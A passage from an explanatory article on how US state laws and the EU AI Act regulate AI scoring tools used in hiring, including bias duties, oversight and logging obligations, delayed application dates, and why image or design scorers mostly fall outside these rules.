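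**Colorado** passed a much broader law in 2024, which would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The new law, which applies from 1 January 2027, drops the general duty of care. It focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones, and giving people a chance to correct their data and ask for human review.

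These laws mostly give applicants information or a right to complain after the fact. Only New York City's law requires a tool to be measured for bias before an employer uses it. A rejected applicant who gets an explanation still can't see how the tool treated everyone else, so notice alone is unlikely to reveal a disparity.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act instead places most obligations on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. It classifies systems for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk, including those that target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. According to its preamble, such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods and perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. A system that performs only a narrow administrative task can be exempt from this category, unless it profiles people.

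Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, document how it works, keep automatic logs and design it so that people can oversee it. They must examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and, if a system keeps learning in use, limit feedback loops. The Act lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. Providers of hiring systems normally check their own compliance and don't need an outside audit.

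The Act requires employers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, assign trained people to oversee it and tell applicants that it is in use. Under the Act, overseers should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio, and a provider could meet the documentation duties with a system that still disadvantages a group.

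These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 delay them until 2 December 2027 for hiring systems. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to launch early. Once the duties apply, breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

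Other EU rules apply in the meantime. The AI Act has banned most systems that infer emotions at work since February 2025, and the European Commission's guidance extends the ban to recruitment. EU data protection law restricts decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could cover a vendor's hiring score, even when an employer formally makes the choice.

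### Scorers of images and designs

Models that score images or designs mostly fall outside these rules. Employment law covers decisions about workers and applicants, and the AI Act's high-risk list contains no category for aesthetic judgement. A developer can use a scorer to filter training images or steer a generator, and the organisers of a design award can use one as a judge, without measuring how it treats different groups.

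Which rules apply depends on how a model is used rather than on what kind of model it is. If an employer used a model that scores designs to shortlist applicants by their portfolios, the rules on hiring would apply. The AI Act also lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, so a model that grades students' essays can fall into that category, while one that judges an essay competition generally does not.
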